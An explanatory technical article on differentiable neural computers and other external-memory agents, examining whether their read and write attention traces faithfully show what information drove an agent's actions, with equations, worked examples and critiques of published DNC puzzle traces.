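# Read and write attention in external-memory agents: what the traces show about reasoning

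## Agents with external memory and the question of faithful explanation

An external-memory agent is a neural network that chooses actions in an environment and stores some of its observations in a matrix outside the network. Each row of the matrix, called a location, holds one vector. At every time step, the network computes weights that determine how much it reads from or writes to each row. Researchers can record these weights over a whole episode and use the record, called a trace, to look up which stored item the agent retrieved just before it acted. Some related agents receive the screen image only through an attention step, so their recorded weights form a map over the image.

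Researchers have used records of read and write attention to describe how agents plan, recall and decide. Whether the records support such descriptions depends on how the attention weights arise and on what counts as a faithful explanation.

### Partial observability and the hidden vector

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In some tasks, the current observation contains everything the agent needs to choose well. Under partial observability, part of the environment's state is hidden, and the best action depends on the history, the sequence of past observations and actions.

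The T-maze is the standard small example of a task that requires memory. In Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001), an agent starts at one end of a corridor with a junction at the other. A "road sign" at the start shows whether the goal lies north or south of the junction, but it is out of view after the first step. Each observation is three binary digits: 011 or 110 at the start, 101 along the corridor, and 010 at the junction. The junction looks the same in every episode, so an agent that acts only on its current observation has to guess. To turn correctly every time, it must remember one bit for the length of the corridor. A correct turn gives a reward of 4, a wrong turn gives −0.1, and either ends the episode. The task is still in use, and *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes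 a version with a corridor of length ten.

A recurrent network retains the bit in a hidden vector. At each step it computes a new hidden vector from the previous one and the current input, $h_t = u(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, and derives its action from the result. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds cells whose contents persist by default and trained gates that admit, release or erase information. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) works similarly. Bakker's LSTM, with three such cells, succeeded in every run at corridor lengths up to 50 and performed gradually worse beyond that. A simpler recurrent network and a table-based learner with one switchable memory bit failed at shorter lengths. These limits depend on the training method as well as the architecture. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) used a different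 learning algorithm, and its LSTM already struggled at length 50. At length 100 its GRU did too.

Training rewards the agent for turning the right way but doesn't constrain how its hidden vector encodes the road sign. That bit may be stored in one cell or spread across many, mixed with the agent's position, and every update can change the encoding. Lambrechts and colleagues measured how much information the hidden vector shares with the belief, which is the probability distribution over the true state given the history. In the 50-step maze, a well-informed agent knows exactly which of 102 states it is in, which amounts to log₂ 102, or about 6.67 bits. The hidden vectors of the best agents reached about 6.5 bits, so they contained nearly all of this information. But this measurement doesn't show where the vector stores the road sign or whether the final turn depended on it.

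### Soft attention

External memory gives the cue an address. The network that receives the input and issues the reading and writing instructions, usually an LSTM, is the controller. To read, it produces a vector called a key or query. A similarity function compares the key with each row of the memory, a softmax turns the similarities into positive weights that sum to one, and the read returns the weighted sum of the rows. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, write this as

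$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,K(k, M_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\beta\,K(k, M_j)\big)}, \qquad r = \sum_i w_i M_i$$

where $M_i$ is row $i$, $k$ the key, $K$ the similarity, $\beta$ a positive number that sharpens the focus, $w$ the read weighting and $r$ the read vector. Take a memory of three rows whose similarities to the key are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$ the weights come to about 0.54, 0.24 and 0.22, and the read vector is a blend of all three rows. With $\beta = 5$ they come to about 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, and the read returns something very close to the first row. The attention is "soft" because every row receives some weight. That makes the whole operation differentiable, so gradient descent can train it together with the rest of the network.

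In the T-maze, such an agent might write the road sign into row 1 at the first step and then, at the junction, produce a key that resembles row 1. The trace would show nearly all the read weight on row 1 when the agent chose a turn, and anyone reading it would conclude that the agent had recalled the sign.

Graves and colleagues noted this advantage in 2014, writing that the pattern of reads and writes is "usually easier to interpret than the internal state of an RNN". But they were describing feedforward controllers, which have no hidden state of their own. A recurrent controller has one, which they compared to a processor's registers, which work alongside main memory. An agent with an LSTM controller could therefore carry the road sign down the corridor in its hidden state and also read row 1 without using what it read.

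### From memory networks to attention bottlenecks

This line of work began with language tasks. Memory networks, which Weston and colleagues proposed in 2014, stored sentences as an array of vectors and selected those relevant to a question. According to *Survey of reasoning using Neural networks* (2017), training them required labels that marked the supporting facts; the 2015 end-to-end version learned from questions and answers alone. The neural Turing machine, also from 2014, gave a network a memory that it could read, write to and erase. In *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016) extended it into the differentiable neural computer (DNC), which adds a mechanism for finding unused rows and a record of the order in which the network wrote to them. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, by Wayne, Hung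 and colleagues (2018), introduced MERLIN, an agent for 3D environments that learns what to store mainly by predicting its own sensory input, with less reliance on reward. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) applied attention to the screen image. Their Atari agent's policy receives the image only as a few attention-weighted summaries, a design known as an attention bottleneck. Work on this design continues, as does debate over how to interpret it. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) argues that several attention heads, each with its own weighting, can give inconsistent pictures of the same agent, and proposes a single attention mask instead.

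The neural Turing machine experiments show what a trace can reveal and how easily a partial trace misleads. In one task, the network had to copy a sequence of random vectors. The write weighting moved along the memory one row at a time, and during output the read weighting visited the same rows in the same order. Graves and colleagues inferred that the network had learned something like a programmer's loop. The network's behaviour supported this inference. After training on sequences of at most 20 vectors, it could copy much longer ones, with some errors at length 120.

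A second task presented a list of items, then repeated one of them and required the next item on the list. The read weights alone suggested that the network had jumped straight to the answer. The write weights and stored vectors supported a different account, in which the network wrote a compressed summary of each item into its own row after seeing it. At query time, it rebuilt the summary of the repeated item, found the matching row, and shifted by one to reach the next item. The read weights were accurate in both accounts, but knowing what the rows contained changed how they were interpreted.

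### Two kinds of readable attention

The word "attention" covers two operations in this literature, and people call both readable. In the DNC and MERLIN, the weights range over stored memories, so a high weight points to something the agent recorded earlier. A memory trace can therefore support statements about recall, such as "the agent retrieved the card it saw four moves ago". In the agent of Mott and colleagues, the weights range over positions in the current view, so an attention map over a single frame supports statements about where on the screen the agent is looking now.

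Both kinds of weight apply to learned vectors rather than raw data. A memory row may combine the current observation with anything the controller was carrying at the time. A position in the Atari agent's view is the output of a convolutional network with a recurrent layer on top, so it can contain traces of neighbouring regions and earlier frames. A weight therefore shows which vector entered the sum, but not what that vector encodes.

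The disputed claim is that attention weights show what information the agent used. Mott and colleagues state it most directly, writing that their attention output permits "direct observation of the information used by the agent to select its actions". *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016), a plain-language account of the DNC, makes a milder claim, that one could analyse how the system used its memory by visualising which locations it read to produce which answers. Mott and colleagues also concede that attention maps do not necessarily give the whole story of a decision, so the dispute is about how much the maps leave out.

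### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A highly plausible explanation can be entirely unfaithful. For example, "The agent turned north because it recalled the road sign" is highly plausible because a person would have done the same, but it is unfaithful if the hidden vector carried the cue and the memory read did not affect the turn.

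This matters for attention in particular because attention maps tend to look sensible. An agent that attends to the enemy ship, for example, attends to what a human player would watch. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human approval measures plausibility and should play no part in assessing faithfulness, because anyone who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue that better human decisions don't prove faithfulness, and imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions but have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg cite attention as an example of a design advertised as "inherently interpretable" and insist that this label be verified like any other claim.

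They do not expect any method to pass perfectly, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes, and a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or range of inputs. A memory trace might be a good guide to an agent in a card game and a poor one to the same agent in a maze. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes the same graded view and adds the condition that a check must be capable of refuting the explanation.

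### Three tests

Sufficiency concerns whether the attended material is enough to reproduce the output. In the T-maze, an experimenter would test this by blanking every memory row except row 1 and checking whether the agent still turned north. Necessity concerns whether the output depends on that material, so the experimenter would blank only row 1 and check whether the turn changed. Research on text classifiers calls this second measure comprehensiveness, and *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark in which human annotators marked the passages that support each answer, helped to standardise both. The usual score is the change in the probability that the model gives to its original output. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that passages resembling those that people choose may still score poorly on the two measures, so a plausible explanation may not be a faithful one.

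Both tests need care when the agent has a recurrent controller, because the hidden vector can also store the cue. Suppose the agent turns north with probability 0.98, and blanking row 1 leaves that probability unchanged. The row was not necessary, but it may still have contributed if the hidden vector held a copy of the cue that was enough by itself. The sufficiency test has the same weakness. An agent that still turns north when only row 1 remains may be relying on its hidden vector, so the experimenter would have to disrupt that as well. Erasure tests assume that the parts of the input contribute independently, as Jacovi and Goldberg make explicit, and redundant storage violates this assumption.

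The scores can also be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a procedure built to inflate them. On one dataset, it raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.13 to 0.61 while the classifier's accuracy score (F1) stayed at 58.2. The comprehensiveness of explanations made of randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65. Agent researchers have had little reason to game such a measure, but the result means that a high score does not prove an explanation is faithful.

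The third test is uniqueness, or whether a different weighting could have given the same output. If the agent copied the road sign into rows 1, 2 and 3, any division of the read weight among those rows returns the same read vector, so a higher weight on row 1 in the trace means little. Different weightings can also give the same output without exact copies. Most of the neural Turing machine experiments used a memory of 128 rows with 20 numbers each, so a read compresses 128 weights into 20 values, and many different spread-out weightings produce an identical result. A weighting concentrated on one row leaves much less room for alternatives. Researchers disagree about how much a failure of uniqueness should count against an explanation, mainly in work on attention in language models.

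### Present, read, and driving the action

Much of the confusion about traces comes from not distinguishing whether a piece of information is present in the agent's state, whether the agent read it, and whether it caused the action.

The presence of information in an agent's memory is the easiest property to establish. Researchers train a decoder, a simple classifier or regression, to recover a variable from the memory or the hidden vector, or they measure shared information as Lambrechts and colleagues did. The same study shows how little presence implies. Lambrechts and colleagues added four randomly drifting variables, irrelevant to the reward, to the T-maze and trained a GRU agent there. The agent learned to play optimally, and its hidden vector lost information about the irrelevant variables during training. The vector still held more information about them than about the maze, because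 there was much more to encode about the drifting variables.

A read weighting provides more evidence, since it records that a particular row entered the read vector. But the layers after the read may not use that vector, and the trace would look the same if they didn't. To establish that the information drove the action, an experimenter has to intervene. In the T-maze, the experimenter could overwrite the stored "north" sign with "south" when the agent is halfway down the corridor, then let the episode continue. If the agent turns south, it was acting on the row. If it still turns north, the trace recorded a read that did not determine the turn.

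## How read and write weights are computed, and what they guarantee

The DNC computes new weightings at every time step from the controller's instructions, the contents of the memory and a record of earlier reads and writes. In Graves and colleagues' equations, the read vector is a weighted sum of memory rows, and a read weight is exactly the coefficient of one row in that sum. Information can also reach the output by several routes that do not appear in the weights. MERLIN has a simpler memory that keeps no record of write order, but its reads are weighted sums of the same kind.

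### The interface vector

The memory at time $t$ is a matrix $M_t$ with $N$ rows of $W$ numbers each. One write head changes it, and $R$ read heads read from it. At the start of each step, the controller receives the current input $x_t$ and the $R$ read vectors from the previous step. It produces an output vector $\upsilon_t$, which goes straight into the agent's output, and an interface vector $\xi_t$, which holds all the instructions for the heads.

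| Instruction | Numbers | Range | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read keys $k^{r,i}_t$ | $W$ per read head | any | content to look for when reading |
| Read strengths $\beta^{r,i}_t$ | 1 per read head | at least 1 | sharpness of that lookup |
| Write key $k^w_t$ and strength $\beta^w_t$ | $W + 1$ | as for reads | content to look for when writing |
| Erase vector $e_t$ | $W$ | 0 to 1 | how much old content to remove |
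| Write vector $v_t$ | $W$ | any | new content |
| Free gates $f^i_t$ | 1 per read head | 0 to 1 | whether to release rows just read |
| Allocation gate $g^a_t$, write gate $g^w_t$ | 2 | 0 to 1 | where to write, and whether to write |
| Read modes $\pi^i_t$ | 3 per read head | non-negative, sum to 1 | how to choose rows for reading |

The interface vector has $RW + 3W + 5R + 3$ numbers per step. Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, used rows of width $W = 64$ and $R = 4$ read heads. For a full DNC of that size, the total is 471.

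A trace records the weightings these instructions produce, but the instructions are harder to interpret. In *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers*, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019) suspected that their DNC handled short copying tasks by using a different key for each repetition. They noted that this was difficult to prove because people cannot easily interpret the keys or the write vectors.

### Content lookup

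Both kinds of head can search the memory by content, with the same softmax lookup as in the neural Turing machine. The weighting $C(M,k,\beta)$ gives row $n$, written $M[n]$, a weight proportional to $\exp(\beta\,D(k, M[n]))$, where $D$ is the cosine similarity:

$$D(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

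Take a memory with three rows of width 2, a key of (1, 0) and a strength of 5.

| Row | Contents | Cosine | exp(5 × cosine) | Weight | Weight × row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 148.41 | 0.876 | (0.876, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.006 | (0, 0.006) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 20.09 | 0.118 | (0.071, 0.095) |

The last column sums to a read vector of about (0.947, 0.101), which is close to the first row with a small contribution from the third.

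The result depends on the size of the memory. Suppose the memory has 192 rows, and all but the matching one are at right angles to the key. At strength 5, the matching row gets a weight of only 0.44, and the other 191 rows share the rest. The controller would have to raise the strength to about 9.8 to give the match a weight of 0.99. A diffuse read weighting may therefore reflect a low strength in a large memory and be a poor measure of how many rows were relevant.

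The lookup also compares the key with the whole row, including the data to be retrieved. Csordás and Schmidhuber describe a network that marks the start of a sequence with a tag in one element of a row and fills the other elements with data. When the network later searches for the tag alone, the data lower the cosine similarity because they make the row vector longer. If the tag is 1 and the data have length 1, the similarity is about 0.71. If the data have length 3, it drops to 0.32, even though the tag matches just as well. So a low weight does not show that a row lacked what the key specified.

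### Finding a row to write to

The write head can use content lookup to revise an existing row, or it can take a free one. To find free rows, the DNC keeps a usage value between 0 and 1 for each row and updates it before every write:

$$\psi_t = \prod_{i=1}^{R}\big(1 - f^i_t\, w^{r,i}_{t-1}\big), \qquad u_t = \big(u_{t-1} + w^w_{t-1} - u_{t-1}\circ w^w_{t-1}\big)\circ \psi_t$$

Here $\circ$ is element-wise multiplication, $w^{r,i}$ is the read weighting of head $i$, and $w^w$ is the write weighting. Each write pushes a row's usage $u_t$ towards 1. Usage falls only when a head has just read the row and that head's free gate is open, which makes the retention $\psi_t$ small.

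The DNC then sorts the rows by usage. If $\phi_t[1]$ is the least used row, $\phi_t[2]$ the next, and so on, the allocation weighting is

$$a_t\big[\phi_t[j]\big] = \big(1 - u_t[\phi_t[j]]\big)\prod_{i=1}^{j-1} u_t\big[\phi_t[i]\big]$$

*A bit-by-bit guide to the equations governing differentiable neural computers* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2017) gives a four-row example. Usages of 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5 give allocation weights of 0.12, 0.016, 0.8 and 0.04. The third row is the least used and gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The first row is the next least used and gets (1 − 0.4) × 0.2 = 0.12. The weights sum to 0.976 rather than 1 because no row is completely free. When every usage is 1, all the allocation weights are 0 and the head can write only by content.

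Releasing a row lowers its usage value but leaves its contents in place, so content lookup can still find them. Csordás and Schmidhuber explain how this causes errors when a DNC has to copy several sequences in turn. A search for the start-of-sequence tag can match the current sequence and a released one with equal scores. The trace would then show the read weight split between a row still in use and a released one.

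The write weighting combines the two ways of choosing a row:

$$w^w_t = g^w_t\big[g^a_t\,a_t + (1 - g^a_t)\,c^w_t\big], \qquad c^w_t = C(M_{t-1}, k^w_t, \beta^w_t)$$

A write gate of 0 cancels the write regardless of the other instructions. The trace contains only the combined weighting, so researchers also need to record the gates to tell whether the head selected a row because it was free or because of its contents.

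### Erase and add

The write itself removes some of the old contents and adds new ones:

$$M_t[n] = M_{t-1}[n]\circ\big(1 - w^w_t[n]\,e_t\big) + w^w_t[n]\,v_t$$

With a write weight of 1 and an erase vector of all ones, the write vector replaces the row. Intermediate values leave a mixture of the old row and the write vector. In another of Pérez-Ortiz's examples, a row holds (0.2, 0.6, 1.2), its write weight is 0.8, the erase vector is (1, 0.5, 0) and the write vector is (−1.5, −1.3, −1.1). Erasing leaves (0.04, 0.36, 1.2), and adding 0.8 times the write vector gives (−1.16, −0.68, 0.32). The third number stays positive because the erase vector's third entry is 0, so the old value of 1.2 was kept in full before the negative number was added. Two other rows have write weights of 0.1, so each also receives a tenth of the write vector.

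### Temporal links and the three read modes

Some tasks require the network to retrieve items in the order in which it stored them. The DNC tracks this order with a precedence weighting $p_t$, which marks the row written most recently, and a link matrix $L_t$:

$$p_t = \Big(1 - \sum_n w^w_t[n]\Big)p_{t-1} + w^w_t$$

$$L_t[n,m] = \big(1 - w^w_t[n] - w^w_t[m]\big)L_{t-1}[n,m] + w^w_t[n]\,p_{t-1}[m]$$

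Both start at zero, and the diagonal of $L_t$ stays at zero. An entry $L_t[n,m]$ close to 1 means that row $n$ was the next row written after row $m$. If the head writes to rows 2, 4 and 1 in that order, with all its weight on one row each time, the matrix has a 1 at $[4,2]$, a 1 at $[1,4]$ and zeros elsewhere. Steps without a write don't change the matrix, so it can link two writes that are many steps apart.

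Each read head then has three candidate weightings. It can move backward or forward along the links from the rows it read at the previous step, or it can look up content in the memory as it stands after the write:

$$b^i_t = L_t^\top w^{r,i}_{t-1}, \qquad c^{r,i}_t = C(M_t, k^{r,i}_t, \beta^{r,i}_t), \qquad f\!w^i_t = L_t\, w^{r,i}_{t-1}$$

$$w^{r,i}_t = \pi^i_t[1]\,b^i_t + \pi^i_t[2]\,c^{r,i}_t + \pi^i_t[3]\,f\!w^i_t$$

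A head that has just read row 4 in the example above would move back to row 2 or forward to row 1. The links have no effect when the content mode has all the weight, and the key has no effect when the forward mode has all the weight.

The link matrix depends only on the write weightings, so anyone with a complete write trace can recompute it exactly. Csordás and Schmidhuber found that diffuse writes added noise to the links and that the forward weightings became more blurred with each repetition of a copied sequence. Following links through several reads compounds the blurring. If each move puts 90% of the weight on the correct row and loses the rest, ten moves leave about 35% on the correct row. In Csordás and Schmidhuber's run, the network hardly used the forward links and relied on content lookup instead.

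### Read vectors and the output

Each read head returns a weighted sum of the rows, and the DNC adds a linear map of all the read vectors to the controller's output:

$$r^i_t = \sum_n w^{r,i}_t[n]\,M_t[n], \qquad y_t = \upsilon_t + W_r\,[r^1_t; \dots; r^R_t]$$

In reinforcement learning, $y_t$ determines the action probabilities. The heads read after the controller has run, so a read can affect the output of the same step only through the matrix $W_r$. The read vectors reach the controller at the next step.

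### What follows from a weight

Substituting the sum for each read vector shows what every row adds to the output:

$$y_t = \upsilon_t + \sum_i\sum_n w^{r,i}_t[n]\; W_r^{(i)} M_t[n]$$

where $W_r^{(i)}$ is the part of $W_r$ that applies to head $i$. The formula is exact and involves no approximation of the network's behaviour. If a row's weight is 0 in every head, the row added nothing to the output through the reads of that step. If its weight is 0.118, it added 0.118 times its mapped contents. A researcher who has logged the memory and knows $W_r$ can calculate each row's direct contribution to the score of each action.

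The write equation gives a second guarantee, that a row whose write weight is 0 does not change. An LSTM's hidden vector has no such guarantee. If the trace shows a full-weight write to an empty row at step 12 and a write weight of 0 on that row at every later step, the row still holds the write vector from step 12, however long the episode lasts.

Both guarantees come from the architecture, so a network with random parameters satisfies them as well as a trained one. They are therefore not evidence that the network has learned to use its memory.

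Besides the read weight, a row's contribution to the action scores depends equally on the row's contents and the matrix $W_r$, and the trace contains neither of these. If an agent has seven actions and rows of width 64, each head's part of $W_r$ turns 64 numbers into seven, so at least 57 independent directions in the row have no effect on the action scores at that step. The agent can therefore put all its read weight on a row whose contents have no effect on those scores.

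The formula also does not predict the outcome of editing a row, because the edit changes the row's similarity to the key and therefore all the content weights. If the weights stayed fixed, the read vector would change by the row's weight times the change in the row.

### The direct path from controller to output

The term $\upsilon_t$ lets the DNC act without its memory. For example, if a T-maze agent's controller output favours north over south by 3 points at the junction, and the memory term favours south by 0.2, the agent turns north with about 94% probability. The read made that turn slightly less likely, yet the trace could still show a read weight of 1 on the row with the road sign.

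Trained networks sometimes come close to this extreme. Franke and colleagues trained several DNCs on bAbI, a set of artificial question-answering tasks, with the same settings but different initial parameters, and only some converged. To measure the memory's influence, they compared each network's performance using the memory output alone with its performance using both terms. Good performance was associated with heavy use of memory, and in the networks that failed to converge, the memory had almost no influence on the answer. Franke and colleagues suspect that the direct path learns faster because it receives the training signal directly, while early memory reads are noisy and the controller may learn to ignore them. They did not isolate that cause. Their networks answered questions rather than acting in an environment, but the output equation is the same for an agent.

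Franke and colleagues' comparison is a sensible first check before interpreting a trace, because the softmax produces weights even when a network ignores its memory.

### What a row contains

The controller outputs the write vector, and Graves and colleagues point out that a recurrent controller's outputs depend on the complete history of its inputs. So only the first write of an episode can depend on just one observation. A vector written at step 20 may summarise all 20 steps, or it may concern step 3 and contain nothing about step 20.

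Repeated writes to a row also mix the vectors stored there. Suppose the head writes to the same row three times, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.3 and an erase vector of all ones. After the third write, the row consists of 35% of the first vector, 35% of the second and 30% of the third, so the latest write has the smallest share. With weaker erasing, more of the older vectors remains.

Small write weights also add up. A weight of 0.01 would be almost invisible in a plot of the trace, but if a row receives that weight at each of 100 steps with full erasing, only about 37% of its original contents remain. A row is guaranteed to stay unchanged only when its write weight is exactly 0, which the allocation and content formulas rarely produce unless the write gate is closed.

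### Reads that feed later writes

At each step, the controller receives the previous read vectors along with the new input, so anything the agent reads can enter the hidden state and then a later write vector. In the T-maze, an agent might write the road sign to row 1 at the first step and read it back at step 2. It could then carry the sign in its hidden state and write it to row 5 at step 20, in a blank stretch halfway down the corridor. At the junction, it would read row 5 and turn correctly. An observer who labelled the rows in the trace by when the agent wrote them would conclude that the agent had recalled nothing useful.

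The reverse error is also possible. An agent may read row 1 at the junction but not need it until a decision several steps later. The read at step $t$ affects the output at $t$ through $W_r$ and can affect every later output through the controller. Read weightings also affect later addressing, because they are the starting point for moving along the links and determine which rows the free gates can release.

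A researcher tracing a piece of information back to its source would have to follow all of these paths through the controller. The weightings cover only the parts of the information's path that run through the memory.

### Row length

A vector's length affects the weighted sum, even though it doesn't affect cosine similarity. Multiplying the third row of the worked example by 10 gives (6, 8). The row's angle to the key stays the same, so the three weights remain 0.876, 0.006 and 0.118, but the read vector changes from (0.947, 0.101) to about (1.587, 0.954).

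The third row now adds (0.711, 0.948), a vector of length 1.18, while the first row adds one of length 0.88. The third row makes the larger contribution even though it has only about an eighth of the weight. The first row still contributes more in the first coordinate, so the ranking depends on which coordinates $W_r$ passes on to the output.

The equations don't limit the size of a write vector, so rows can differ in length. The cosine with an empty row, one that is all zeros, is undefined, and Csordás and Schmidhuber note that implementations add a small constant to the denominator. The empty row then has a similarity of 0 and receives some weight, though it adds nothing to the read vector. If the 191 non-matching rows in the 192-row memory were all empty, the read vector would be 0.44 times the matching row, and so have exactly the right direction, but the trace would show most of the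 weight on empty rows. Multiplying each weight by the length of its row corrects for both long rows and empty ones, at least for the read vector.

### Different weightings with the same read vector

If the original example had a fourth row identical to the first, (1, 0), content lookup would give rows 1 and 4 a weight of 0.467 each, row 2 a weight of 0.003 and row 3 a weight of 0.063. The read vector would be about (0.972, 0.054). Moving the combined 0.934 from rows 1 and 4 entirely to either row would give the same read vector and therefore the same output. If the agent wrote the two copies at different times, the three weightings suggest different accounts of what it recalled.

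A row that is the midpoint of two others also allows substitutions, since moving 0.2 of weight from it and adding 0.1 to each of the others leaves the read vector unchanged. Such substitutions always exist in a large enough memory. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved this in *On Identifiability in Transformers* for transformers, the networks behind current language models, whose attention heads also return weighted sums. The same argument applies to a single DNC read. An alternative weighting has to reproduce the $W$ numbers of the read vector and keep the same total, which gives $W + 1$ equations for $N$ unknown weights. When $N$ is greater than $W + 1$, the weights can change in at least $N - W - 1$ independent directions without affecting the read. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough change in any of these directions keeps them valid.

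The memory that Franke and colleagues used has 192 rows of width 64, which gives at least 127 such directions. Csordás and Schmidhuber's copying experiments used 16 rows of width 16, for which the count doesn't guarantee any. A DNC read weighting may also add up to less than 1 when the head follows links. Without a fixed total, there is one fewer equation, so alternative weightings can exist as soon as $N$ exceeds $W$.

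When a weighting is concentrated on a few rows, fewer other weightings give the same read vector because, as Brunner and colleagues note, weights close to 0 cannot become negative. If one row has all the weight, another weighting with the same total can give the same read vector only if that row is a weighted average of other rows.

Brunner and colleagues also propose removing the ambiguity by subtracting the component of the weighting that has no effect on the output. They call the remainder "effective attention", which gives identical rows equal weight. In BERT, a language model whose heads have width 64, effective and original attention were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and diverged more as texts got longer. Effective weights can be negative, so they are awkward to read as shares of attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that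 keeps the weights a probability distribution.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder et al., 2021) objects that the proof counts weightings that no attention head could produce. A head computes its weights from keys and queries, and the dimension of those vectors limits which weightings are possible. The paper concludes that attention weights are closer to unique than the proof suggests, but still not reliably unique.

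The objection is a serious one for the DNC, because content lookup always gives duplicate rows equal weights and so could never put the whole 0.934 on row 1. More generally, if all rows have the same length and the head uses content lookup alone, different weightings that the head can produce always give different read vectors. This is because the read vector is then proportional to the gradient of a convex function, the logarithm of the softmax denominator, with respect to the key direction times the strength. Two settings of the key and strength with the same gradient must have the same weights.

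Either condition can fail in a trained DNC. Rows can differ in length, and a head that follows a temporal link can land on one copy and not the other. The uneven weights then record the route the head took, but the read vector would have been the same if the head had landed on the other copy.

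## Memory traces of differentiable neural computers solving puzzles

In 2016, Graves and colleagues published memory traces from differentiable neural computers trained on three puzzles. One network followed routes on a map of the London Underground, another looked for the shortest path through a graph, and a third rearranged blocks to meet a stored goal. They concluded that the block-moving network had learned to make a plan. Their main evidence came from a decoder trained on the memory's contents, because the weightings alone could not establish this.

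### A route on the London Underground

The network received the map as a list of triples, each with a departure station, an arrival station, and a line with its direction. It had trained only on random graphs with numbered nodes and edges, so all its information about the Underground came from the list. In the published trace, the map covers seven stations and has 18 triples. The query starts at Victoria and gives seven one-stop instructions: north on the Victoria line twice, east on the Central line, south on the Northern line, west on the Piccadilly line, north on the Bakerloo line, and east on the Central line again. The network then had to output the complete triple for each leg without further input.

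The write weightings show that the network stored each triple in its own row and then stored the instructions. While the network answered, one read head followed the temporal links forward and retrieved the instructions in the order the network had stored them. The other read head used content lookup to find the stations. For the last leg, its key decoded as a triple with a departure station and a line but no destination. The row with the highest read weight held the whole triple, Oxford Circus to Tottenham Court Road, which was the correct answer.

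Graves and colleagues trained the decoder, a logistic regression, on 40,000 write vectors to recover the triple that the network had just received. They then applied it to the key, a kind of vector absent from its training data. The sensible result is informative because a key has to resemble a row for cosine similarity to select it. But their diagram omits labels that did not occur in the episode, so the decoded triples may look cleaner than they were.

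The last leg is also an awkward example because the network could have carried the answer in its hidden state. The route leaves Oxford Circus eastbound on the Central line on both the third and seventh legs, so the network had already output Tottenham Court Road four steps earlier. Overwriting the arrival station in that memory row would show whether the network took the answer from memory.

There is better evidence that the network depended on its memory for the map as a whole. Graves and colleagues gave a trained traversal network different numbers of memory rows and triples. The number of rows it needed rose with the number of triples, as expected if each triple takes up a row.

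The networks in two copying experiments had feedforward controllers, so they could not have stored the sequences in a hidden state. In one experiment, a network with ten memory rows copied a series of sequences totaling 50 vectors. The trace showed it releasing rows as soon as it had read them and then writing to them again. In the other, networks without a link matrix could not easily copy a sequence in the right order. Both experiments support the general account of how DNCs use rows and links, though copying is a simpler task than finding a route.

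### Searching outward from both ends

In the shortest-path task, the query named a start node and an end node. The network then had ten steps without input, called the planning phase, before it output a path. Graves and colleagues decoded which edges it was reading and wrote that this "suggests" it explored the links radiating out from both ends until it found a connecting path. Their evidence is a video of one random graph. The reads begin with edges attached to the start and end nodes and appear to move further out as the phase goes on. The network also writes to several rows that hold edges, perhaps to mark them as visited. When it outputs the path, it reads the outgoing edges of each node along it.

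This does not clearly show how much of the path the network had found before it began to answer. While answering, it received the edge it had just chosen as input, and the researchers restricted its output to edges that leave the current node. It could have chosen each edge during the answer from those it was reading, with only partial guidance from the planning phase.

In *DNCs Require More Planning Steps*, Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues (2024) trained their own DNCs on shortest-path problems, then varied the number of planning steps from 0 to 300 without retraining. A network trained with ten planning steps, the number used in 2016, worked only when it had between about 5 and 15, whereas a network that searches until it finds a path and then waits should do no worse with extra steps. A network trained with one planning step per edge of the graph did fit this search account, with low accuracy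 below a threshold number of steps and stable accuracy above it.

The phrase "until a connecting path was found" may therefore be wrong for the 2016 network, which had the same ten-step training. The network could have planned for a fixed number of steps, even if its reads did spread outward. Shamshoum and colleagues also point out that a DNC could learn to store a node and its neighbours in one row. One read would then return several edges, and a plot that labels each row with one edge would misrepresent the search.

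### Goals stored for a block puzzle

The third puzzle, Mini-SHRDLU, is named after Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, an AI program that moved blocks on instruction. The version Graves and colleagues report has a three-by-three board and up to six numbered blocks. The agent can move the top block of one column to another column, which gives six possible moves, or it can pass. Before moving anything, it receives up to ten goals. Each goal has a letter and up to six constraints, such as "block 6 below block 2", and the constraints arrive one per step. A cue then names one of the letters, and the agent must rearrange the blocks to satisfy that goal. It learns by reinforcement, mainly from the number of constraints it satisfies. It sees the board at every step, including while the goals arrive.

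The published trace shows an episode with four goals and 15 constraints. The network wrote the goals to sequences of memory rows and was then cued with goal T, which had six constraints. Although the network had received seven constraints for other goals since those for goal T, its read heads focused on the rows for goal T, and it solved the puzzle in the fewest possible moves.

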